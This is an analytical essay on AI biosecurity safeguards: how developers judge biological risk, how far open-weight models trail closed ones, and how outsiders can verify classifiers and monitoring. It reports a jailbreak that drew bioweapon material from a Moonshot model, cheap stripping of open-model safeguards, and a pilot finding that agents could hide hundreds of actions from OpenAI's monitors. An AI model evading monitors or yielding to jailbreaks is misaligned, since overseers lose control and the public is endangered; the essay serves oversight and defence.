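Those are the institute's words, and Mistral's own record is mixed. In the letter it signed, Mistral acknowledged that open weights carry risks. It also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but METR had counted no safety policy from it by the end of 2025. Mistral may believe that the risks are real but small, or it may have signed because signing required little of it.

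Cohere's doubts are better documented, since some of its researchers helped write the sceptical 2024 paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. But a developer can sincerely hold that paper's view and still be out of date, because a judgement about 2024 models is weak evidence about 2026 models.

### A model thought too weak to matter

A developer may accept that AI could be dangerous in biology but think its own model is not yet capable enough to be. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, took this position when it released its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent tested Hy4 and found it could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier to carry out.

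UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* reports that, according to Tencent, Hy4 has extensive knowledge of biology but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. This weakness is reassuring about new weapons, which an attacker would have to design, but less so about known ones, since a novice trying to make a known pathogen needs existing knowledge more than original ideas.

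Tencent's conclusion may still be right. The company said it would publish a report on its safety testing when it released the weights, and outsiders will need that report to judge. They will want to know whether Tencent tested the model with its refusals switched off, and what score it would have considered concerning.

More careful developers reason similarly, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Haiku 5.5 lighter testing. In August 2025 Google DeepMind said its then most powerful model might have dangerous biological abilities, yet the Future of Life Institute records that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below even the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind found that the newer model could give highly accurate and actionable information, but not instructions complete enough for the critical stages. The company may have reached a different judgement because it changed its tests, which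 would make the two results hard to compare.

A mistake of this kind is much more serious with open weights, because Tencent cannot add a filter to copies of Hy4 that people have already downloaded. Users can also train a downloaded model further or connect it to better tools, so Tencent has to judge what Hy4 could do after such changes as well as what it can do now.

### Relying on national rules

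The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving safety to the Chinese government. None of them has published a frontier safety policy, and one reviewer described their deference as a strategy of "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI. This is the reviewers' account, and Alibaba, for instance, did not answer the institute's survey.

China's binding rules on AI carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A Chinese company therefore has a sensible reason to put its effort into meeting those rules and little into writing voluntary promises. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese developers make so few voluntary commitments. American companies have rewritten theirs, so a published promise is not always worth more than obedience to a regulator.

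China's binding rules don't cover biology, so a developer could obey all of them without testing what its model knows about pathogens. The institute found no national regulation or standard that explicitly covers the extreme risks of advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons among the dangers, but its specific testing requirement covers cyberattacks. A national framework calls for attention to the spread of knowledge about biological weapons, but it is only guidance.

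### Pressure to catch up

Developers with less capable models have an extra reason to delay safeguards. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but matches them in some categories. Such a company can gain customers by spending a month narrowing the gap, and may lose some if it spends that month on biological filters instead. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei describes, and it puts more pressure on companies that are behind.

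Mindgard jailbroke an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, over a week and reported that it then produced dangerous material, including on biological weapons. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and CBS News does not report whether anyone checked the biological answers for accuracy. Still, Moonshot did not reply to Mindgard or CBS, which is a poor response to such a warning.

Moonshot has published nothing confirming that it lags behind because of competition. Sunil and Baptista describe competition among Chinese developers as cutthroat, but those developers all face it and have not all behaved the same way.

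### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and from a D to a D+, between the winter and summer editions of the index. Its work on biology appears to have improved more than its grade. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found its biological testing less thorough than that of Anthropic or OpenAI. For its Muse Spark model, Meta ran a much wider set of tests and concluded that without safeguards the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology. It said its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

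Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same move about a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the dangers of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. If the reshuffle was the cause, a lagging developer can catch up fairly quickly under new leaders, and could presumably slip back the same way. One reviewer still considered Meta's written policy inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

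xAI went the other way, from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The reviewers criticised it for reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children, for weak governance and for gaps in its testing, and it failed to answer the survey for the first time. Biology was not the main reason. In fact xAI's disclosure on biology has improved, from nothing in June 2025 to a claim about filters that August and an assessment of Grok 4.20 in April 2026. The institute graded it on the older Grok 4.1.

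### China's developers change course on hacking

In July 2026 the policy researcher Mark Witzke told Shen (2026), of the South China Morning Post, that China might come to see open models as too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approached those of the leading American systems. By November he looked partly right. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that several of China's top developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent with Hy4, had reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

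The changes came after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models might also face limits on their use abroad. The timing suggests that the companies acted partly in anticipation of the law. This is unlikely to be their only reason, because Z.ai had carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, and Tencent described its approach as a matter of responsibility.

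Tencent's method is the most relevant to biology. The company excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems from Hy4's training data, but kept material on finding and fixing flaws. An open-weight developer could treat dangerous virology in much the same way, and downloaded copies of the model would keep the protection. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called the approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one.

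There is no sign yet that any of these companies has done this for biology. Tencent says it also considered harmful biological research when designing Hy4, but the only removals it has described concern hacking. For biology, it relies on its finding that the model is too weak to help. Ding and Anderson mention no biological measures at Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. The draft ban gives the companies little reason to take any, since it singles out only attacks on infrastructure, governments and armed forces.

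Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, "and soon the bio ability", would reach the point where they could do real harm. Alibaba may be the best placed to prepare for that. It has kept its newest model's weights private, perhaps for other reasons, so it can run a biological classifier on all use of that model, but it has not said whether it will.

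## How much protection is left when one developer has no safeguards

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards cover only the people who use those companies' models. Someone whose question Claude refuses can ask another model, and if that model is nearly as capable and answers freely, the refusal delays them by a few minutes. The least protected capable model therefore limits how much protection all the careful companies can provide together.

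### A formula for what remains

Suppose that every would-be attacker starts with a careful company's model. Count the uplift they would get if no company had safeguards as 100%. How much of it remains depends on three numbers:

- **f** is the share of attackers who get past the careful companies' safeguards and receive full help.
- **m** is the share of blocked attackers who move to an unprotected model.
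- **r** is the uplift the unprotected model gives, as a share of what the careful companies' models would have given.

share remaining = f + (1 − f) × m × r

With f = 0.01, m = 0.5 and r = 0.7, the share remaining is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 36%. Safeguards that stop 99% of attackers would then remove only 64% of the uplift. All three inputs are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

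| Change to the example | Share of uplift remaining |
|---|---|
| No change | 35.7% |
| f falls to 0, so the safeguards are perfect | 35.0% |
| f rises tenfold, to 0.10 | 41.5% |
| m halves, to 0.25 | 18.3% |
| r halves, to 0.35 | 18.3% |
| m rises to 1, so every blocked attacker switches | 70.3% |

Once f is small, the remaining uplift depends almost entirely on m multiplied by r. A careful company that perfected its classifiers would reduce the remaining uplift by less than one percentage point. If the unprotected developer installed safeguards that also let through 1%, the share of uplift remaining would fall from 36% to about 1.3%.

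That large gain depends on there being only one unprotected model. If a second unprotected model has an r of 0.6, attackers can switch to it, and protecting the better model reduces the share only to about 31%. Several developers now release capable open-weight models, so persuading one of them to change course would achieve much less than persuading all of them.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that every attacker starts with a careful company. If a fifth of them went straight to the unprotected model, about 43% of the uplift would remain.

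### How far open models trail

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative for a blocked user, and the gap in capability between them and the best closed models gives a rough idea of r.

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of general ability. On that index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

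The US government's estimate of the lag is longer. CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so its figure is probably more reliable for that model. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

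These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI's four-month estimate is for the gap between open and closed models from any country. Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models, and found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed models at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. It also said the results do not support inferences about other abilities,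 so they do not show how large the gap is in biology.

None of these estimates measures dangerous biology, but CAISI's detailed scores suggest that the gap varies a lot by subject. On one set of hard hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On difficult olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, they scored 75% and 79%. Open models may be closer to the leading models on written science questions than in hacking, although answering such questions is very different from helping someone grow a virus.

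SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which involved knowledge with both good and harmful uses. It did refuse some of CAISI's private questions, so whether it refuses depends on what the tester asks.

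To turn a gap in months into a value for r, one has to assume how fast uplift is growing. If it doubles at a steady rate, then

r = 2^(−gap ÷ doubling time)

If uplift doubles every year, a six-month gap gives an r of about 0.7, the value in the example. A four-month gap gives 0.79, which would leave 40% of the uplift, and an eight-month gap gives 0.63, which would leave 32%. The disagreement between Epoch AI and CAISI over the gap matters less than the uncertainty about the doubling time, because if uplift doubled every six months, an eight-month gap would give an r of only 0.4.

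Growth may also differ between the two kinds of uplift. A model needs only a certain amount of skill to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Once an open model has that skill, a better closed model adds little, so r is close to 1. For new weapons, even the best models still perform poorly, so each improvement could matter and r may be much lower.

Open models also keep improving, so the danger from unprotected models can grow even if r stays at 0.7. Anthropic and OpenAI first added stronger biological safeguards between May and July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. By April 2026 anyone could download a model with general abilities similar to GPT-5's. If the two companies were right to take precautions in 2025, the same reason probably now applies to models that no company controls.

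### RAND's study of open-weight models

In 2026, Guerra and her team at RAND tested the biology abilities of several open-weight models. She told RAND that these were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was cheap and easy enough for many capable actors.

The finding about safeguards matters because an open model's refusals would otherwise reduce r. Guerra described the results only in general terms in that interview, so "comparable" could mean an r of 0.7 or 0.95.

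However, the Combating Terrorism Center, a research group at the US Military Academy at West Point, notes that removing refusals from the largest models is unreliable and can often make them less capable. An attacker might then have to choose between a weaker model that answers everything and a stronger one that sometimes refuses.

Many people would not need to remove a model's safeguards, because they could use a model that rarely refuses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models from ten major developers declined biology requests that they should refuse to the general public. The highest and lowest refusal rates were more than 90 percentage points apart. Some of the models date from 2022 and would be of little use to an attacker, but a user's chance of being refused still depends heavily on which model he picks.

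Developers of open models rarely produce the evidence needed to determine r. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing models that anyone can alter, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

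A developer can still reduce r before it releases a model, most promisingly by filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### What the forecasters expected

The formula concerns uplift, but the public cares about the chance of an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates of how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The estimates came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters invited for their strong records in forecasting tournaments.

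The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other assumed AI abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. If the rate stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. An expert who thought the milestone was years away may have imagined a world in which AI was also much better at everything else, so the 1.5% estimate may not describe the risk now. The early result shows that the experts underestimated AI's progress, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous that progress is.

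To study safeguards, the institute used a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models had to have closed weights, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and the major economies required DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from the 1.5% it is often quoted next to.

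On these figures, the measures would remove almost 90% of the risk that AI had added. But the experts assumed the measures would be mandatory for everyone. If the most advanced models had to have closed weights, a blocked attacker would have no comparable open model to switch to, so m multiplied by r would be close to zero. Screening would also make materials harder to get, whichever model the attacker used.

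Voluntary safeguards at a few companies do neither of these things. Even the US government's voluntary review of AI models apparently leaves out those with open weights (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). If 36% of the added risk remained, as in the example, the annual risk would be about 0.64%, roughly twice the starting level. That figure relies on the simplifying assumption that risk rises in proportion to uplift, but it is a fairer guide to what voluntary action could achieve than the study's 0.4%.

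### Who would switch

The strongest reason to doubt the 36% figure is that m might be much lower than 0.5. Some people who ask a chatbot about biological weapons are curious, angry or unwell, and will give up after a refusal. Others may not know that less protected models exist. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, although many companies offer them online for a small fee.

There is some evidence that malicious users don't automatically seek out the least protected model. CBS News reported that Anthropic banned people in 2026 for work that could support biological weapons. These users were on Claude when capable open models were freely available. They may have wanted the better model, or used the one they knew.

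The formula also leaves out the benefit of monitoring. An attacker who tries a careful company's model first may attract an investigator's attention before he moves on, so a safeguard that only sends him elsewhere can still help to catch him. This help is limited if he spreads his questions across several companies' models. RAND's 2026 biosecurity strategy warns that people who probe several models leave signs that look ambiguous to each company but form a worrying pattern when combined (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*).

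The value of m also depends on the attacker. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off information and materials could stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group or a state would be harder to block and might respond more to the risk of getting caught. If 30% of blocked lone individuals switched and r was 0.7, about 22% of their uplift would remain. For organised groups, 95% of whom might switch, about 67% would remain.

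The people most likely to switch models after a refusal are probably also the most dangerous. Anyone patient enough for months of laboratory work would surely spend an afternoon looking for another model, while someone who gives up after one refusal was unlikely to finish that work anyway. The share who switch, m, could therefore be low among everyone who asks a dangerous question but close to 1 among those patient enough to do the laboratory work. Nobody seems to have measured m for either group.

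### Information is only one step

Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" toward an attack. An attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a deadly agent isn't as simple as having the right genetic material. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports both views, since few novices finished the core tasks with or without AI.

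This is a good argument that the total risk is lower than test scores suggest, but it does little to solve the substitution problem for voluntary safeguards. If models give little uplift, Claude's safeguards prevent little harm and an open model adds little, so the share of protection remaining is still about 36%, but there is less protection to begin with.

Help with a single step can also matter more than it seems to. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a one-in-ten chance at each, so his chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. If a model doubles his chance at just one step, his overall chance also doubles, to two in 10,000. The risk from any one novice remains tiny, but the increase could matter if a great many people tried.

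Forecasters seem to expect a smaller effect than this simple multiplication gives. The Forecasting Research Institute showed a group of them the results of the laboratory trial, and most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Some may have reasoned that many of the people able to cause an outbreak would not need a model's help.

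The later steps are also useful places for controls because an attacker has to go through them whichever model he uses. Controls on materials can stop someone who got his information from an open model, which no improvement to Claude's classifiers can do. International gaps limit these controls too, and RAND found that several of the measures in its strategy lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

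### What a delay is worth

If open models match closed ones within four to eight months, safeguards on closed models mostly delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. In the institute's influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Delaying that increase by six months would avoid nearly half a percentage point of risk, or about one chance in 210 of such an epidemic. A classifier that adds 1% to a company's computing costs would be a very small expense for that benefit alone.

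The delay is more useful if governments and companies use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap in hacking as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In biology, vaccine researchers could use the months in the same way, and governments could use the newest closed models to learn which abilities are likely to become public next.

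But RAND expects some of the defences in its strategy to take years to build, test and introduce. If governments begin work on these only when a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, an open model will probably cross it a few months later, before the defences are ready.

Governments may still have time to prepare. Guerra said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). For an ability that no model has yet, governments have the time the leading companies take to develop it, plus the months an open model takes to catch up. A careful company can give them more time in the first period by warning them early and can lengthen the second by guarding its weights, but it can't make a rival keep its weights closed.

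## How outsiders can check that a safeguard is in place

Customers see a model's answers and refusals but not its classifier. To work out whether a safeguard exists, outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on evidence that the company produces or controls.

One way to weigh that evidence is by how easily a developer without a working safeguard could produce it. Such a developer could easily write a policy, but would find it much harder to pass surprise tests every month for a year. The table orders the evidence from weak to strong on that basis. Misuse reports and whistleblowers come at the end because they can be very revealing but nobody can obtain them on demand.

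| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | What the company says it will do | It costs little to write, and the company can rewrite it |
| Claim in a system card | That the company says a particular model has a safeguard | The safeguard may be narrow, or absent for some customers |
| Test results with numbers and method | How the safeguard handled certain requests | The company chooses the requests and what to publish |
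| Third-party testing before release | That someone outside the company tried to break it | The tested version may differ from the one customers get later |
| Repeated testing of the public product | That the safeguard still works | Testers see only what their own accounts get |
| Audit of logs, budgets and staff | Which traffic the safeguard covers and who maintains it | The company may limit what auditors see or publish |
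| Report of real misuse caught | That monitoring found something | It gives no count of what monitoring missed |
| Whistleblower | What the company did not disclose | One person may be mistaken, and silence may reflect fear |

### Policies and claims

All twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 include some intention to set up internal or external oversight. METR found that nine cover when or how often the company will test its models, but only seven express an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A company could therefore follow its policy and still never install a classifier, because its tests failed to reveal the model's dangerous abilities.

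A claim in a system card is better evidence because it concerns a particular model, and someone may expose it if it's false. But "we use filters" could describe a system that checks every answer or one that only searches the question for a few words. Test results are much more useful, provided the company reports how many requests it tried and what kind.

### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model answered 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, after n independent tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests.

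Even if each try has only a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a user who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Failure rate per try | Tests without a failure needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% | 693 |
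| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% | 6,931 |

A company could report that its model refused all 300 test questions even when a user who spent an afternoon trying would probably get an answer to one of them.

The calculation also makes most real tests look stronger than they are, because it assumes that the requests are independent. If the 300 requests are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better than their early ones.

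The type of request outsiders send matters at least as much as the number, because thousands of plain requests reveal very little about how a model handles jailbreaks.

A fixed list of questions also loses its value once developers know it, because they can train a model to refuse exactly those questions. Testers can address this by hiding the questions and changing them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety tests, holds prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them. Cryptographic methods can hide the questions even from the company that runs the model. Google DeepMind researchers described a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In a trial with a confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took little more than a minute. Secrecy is especially useful in biology because a published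 list of dangerous questions could itself help an attacker.

### Two developers' claims, line by line

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and xAI both said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities and that they had added safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 in July but only announced in August that the model needed safeguards. Stein-Perlman read both companies' accounts that month. At the time, Anthropic's was among the most detailed in the industry, while xAI's was sparse.

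| Developer | What it claimed | What it showed | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers block dangerous biological answers | A plan and test results, which Stein-Perlman thought decent evidence of robustness | Whether the classifiers are always on |
| Anthropic | Its weights are safe from most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | A written standard, which excludes insiders who have or can request access to certain systems | Whether the defences would hold |
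| xAI | "Filters" stop chemical and biological abuse | Nothing on what the filters are or how well they work | What the filters block, and for whom |
| xAI | Without filters, the model answers 0% of harmful requests, or 1% with a jailbreak | The percentages | How the model did in outside tests, which nobody had published |
| xAI | Its weights are safe from a motivated thief who does not work for a state | No justification | Almost everything |

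Anthropic's account of its classifiers gave test results, with numbers and a method. Its account of its security was much weaker evidence, but it was detailed enough for Stein-Perlman to find a fault. He suspected that Anthropic had excluded some insiders from its security standard because it could not meet the old one.

xAI's refusal rates look more impressive than they are. A rate of 0% could mean anything from excellent protection to a short list of questions. Even if the 1% rate under a jailbreak is accurate, a user who made 100 independent attempts would probably get an answer. Those figures were for the model without its filters, so the whole system may do better, but xAI gave outsiders no way to estimate by how much. Stein-Perlman found the security claim very implausible, noting that even Google does not claim to be that secure.

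A reader who only counted criticisms might conclude that Anthropic had the worse safeguards, because its account contained more information for critics to assess. The risk of being misjudged this way gives every developer a small incentive to publish less.

Anthropic and xAI have both published more since then. Anthropic's 2026 classifier study gives failures per attempt, the kind of figure used in the calculations above. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 helps show whether the model needs a filter, but not whether the filter works. Even Anthropic's better numbers come from tests of a design, which can work well in a study without running on every product the company sells.

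### Testing before release

Outside assessors can check a developer's own tests or run new ones. In the first approach, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory, the assessor looks at how the developer reached its conclusion and whether the evidence supports it. This can catch a bad argument, but independent tests are more likely to reveal a danger the developer never looked for.

Confirmatory work can still be uncomfortable for the company. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. The review concerned AI's effect on AI research, not biology, but it shows that a company sometimes lets outsiders publish an unfavourable verdict.

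In biology, SecureBio runs its own tests of models before release, most recently on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tries to test a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also published its own report on GPT-5.5, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary. Independent testing like this is about the best evidence available on the day a model comes out.

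A test of a safeguard provides much less evidence about later months than about the time of the test, because developers can adjust a classifier at any time and users find new ways to attack it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

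### What government testers may see and publish

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had by then spent more than a year evaluating the company's models, including their chemical and biological abilities.

AISI examined OpenAI's biological safeguards in unusual depth. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototypes, internal policies, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI met with OpenAI weekly while testing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed how it enforced its policies, retrained models and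 altered its software.

Testers with this much access can assess each layer of protection separately. They can measure what a classifier adds by attacking a version without it and then one with it, which no member of the public can do. The weekly meetings also let them check whether a repair worked.

The public got much less information. OpenAI's account gave the number of reports and the general kinds of repair, which is not enough to calculate how often an attack would still succeed. A dozen reports could mean that the safeguards were poor, or that AISI was very good at finding faults. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a full report as a manual. But the institutes could publish how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and whether the repairs continued to work, without describing the attacks.

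Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, CAISI could download it, test it and publish its findings without Z.ai's cooperation. With a closed model, the company decides whether to give a tester early access or a version without its safeguards. A voluntary agreement does not let either institute demand these, and a company unhappy with a finding could offer less access next time. The public may therefore get franker government reports about open-weight models, which companies can't protect, than about closed ones.

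### Testing the product people actually use

Outsiders can detect that a company has weakened a classifier or switched it off since release only by repeatedly testing the public product. Stein-Perlman thought some companies' safeguards were adequate "if enabled" but could not tell whether they were always running.

Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of a tester's requests at launch, and the company later loosens it so that it fails on 5%. A tester who sends 300 new requests a month would expect about 3 failures before the change and 15 after it. If she reports a change whenever she sees eight or more failures, she will be wrong in about 1% of months when nothing has changed, and she will have about a 98% chance of catching the loosening in its first month. Catching a change from 0.1% to 0.5% just as reliably would take 3,000 requests a month. Catching a company that switched off its classifier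 would take far fewer requests, as long as they included jailbreaks that the model would not refuse without the classifier.

Users sometimes detect a classifier by accident. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped in the middle of a sentence that mentioned biological monitoring, and he guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off a filter. Such mistakes annoy users, but they suggest that a classifier is running. Outsiders could check for this regularly, with little effort and without collecting dangerous answers, by asking a fixed set of harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects. A sudden fall in refusals would be a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that the classifier had become more accurate.

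A serious tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests looks like an attacker, and a company with good monitoring should ban the account. The company can exempt known testers from bans, but it can then recognise them and treat their requests more strictly than everyone else's. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. A better arrangement would let evaluators use ordinary paid accounts that the company cannot identify, with a senior contact who can confirm afterwards that the activity was a test.

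An outside evaluator's tests cover only the kinds of account the evaluator holds, and a company may apply different rules to business customers, vetted laboratories or older models. SecureBio's comparison of 52 models shows that testing across the market is practical, but a single round of tests cannot detect later changes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone inside the company could settle many of these questions directly. Logs would show what share of biological conversations the classifier read and every change to its blocking threshold. Budgets would show how much computing power and how many investigators the company pays for. Staff could explain which customers have exemptions and why.

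Auditors have no settled rules for such work in AI. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone at the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to MINT Research, AVERI argues in its framework that a credible audit requires deep access.

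In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Both companies have since made arrangements, on very different terms.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but if it upsets Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

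In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His objection is fair for an audit of the whole company, but six people could check something as specific as whether the biological classifiers ran on all the models that were supposed to have them.

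OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

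This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

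Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's criticism.

The more basic problem for biosecurity is that none of these assessments covers the filters that stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR at the largest training run of a certain kind, Transluce at OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire at what happens inside models during training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either.

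In an earlier pilot of this kind of access, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. People testing the public product would have been very unlikely to find that vulnerability.

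OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pilot is good evidence that the monitoring system existed and had flaws in July, but much weaker evidence that it works now.

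By late November, the September promises had led to contracts, access for a small number of researchers and some useful work on AI agents. There seems to be no published embedded assessment of any company's biological safeguards.

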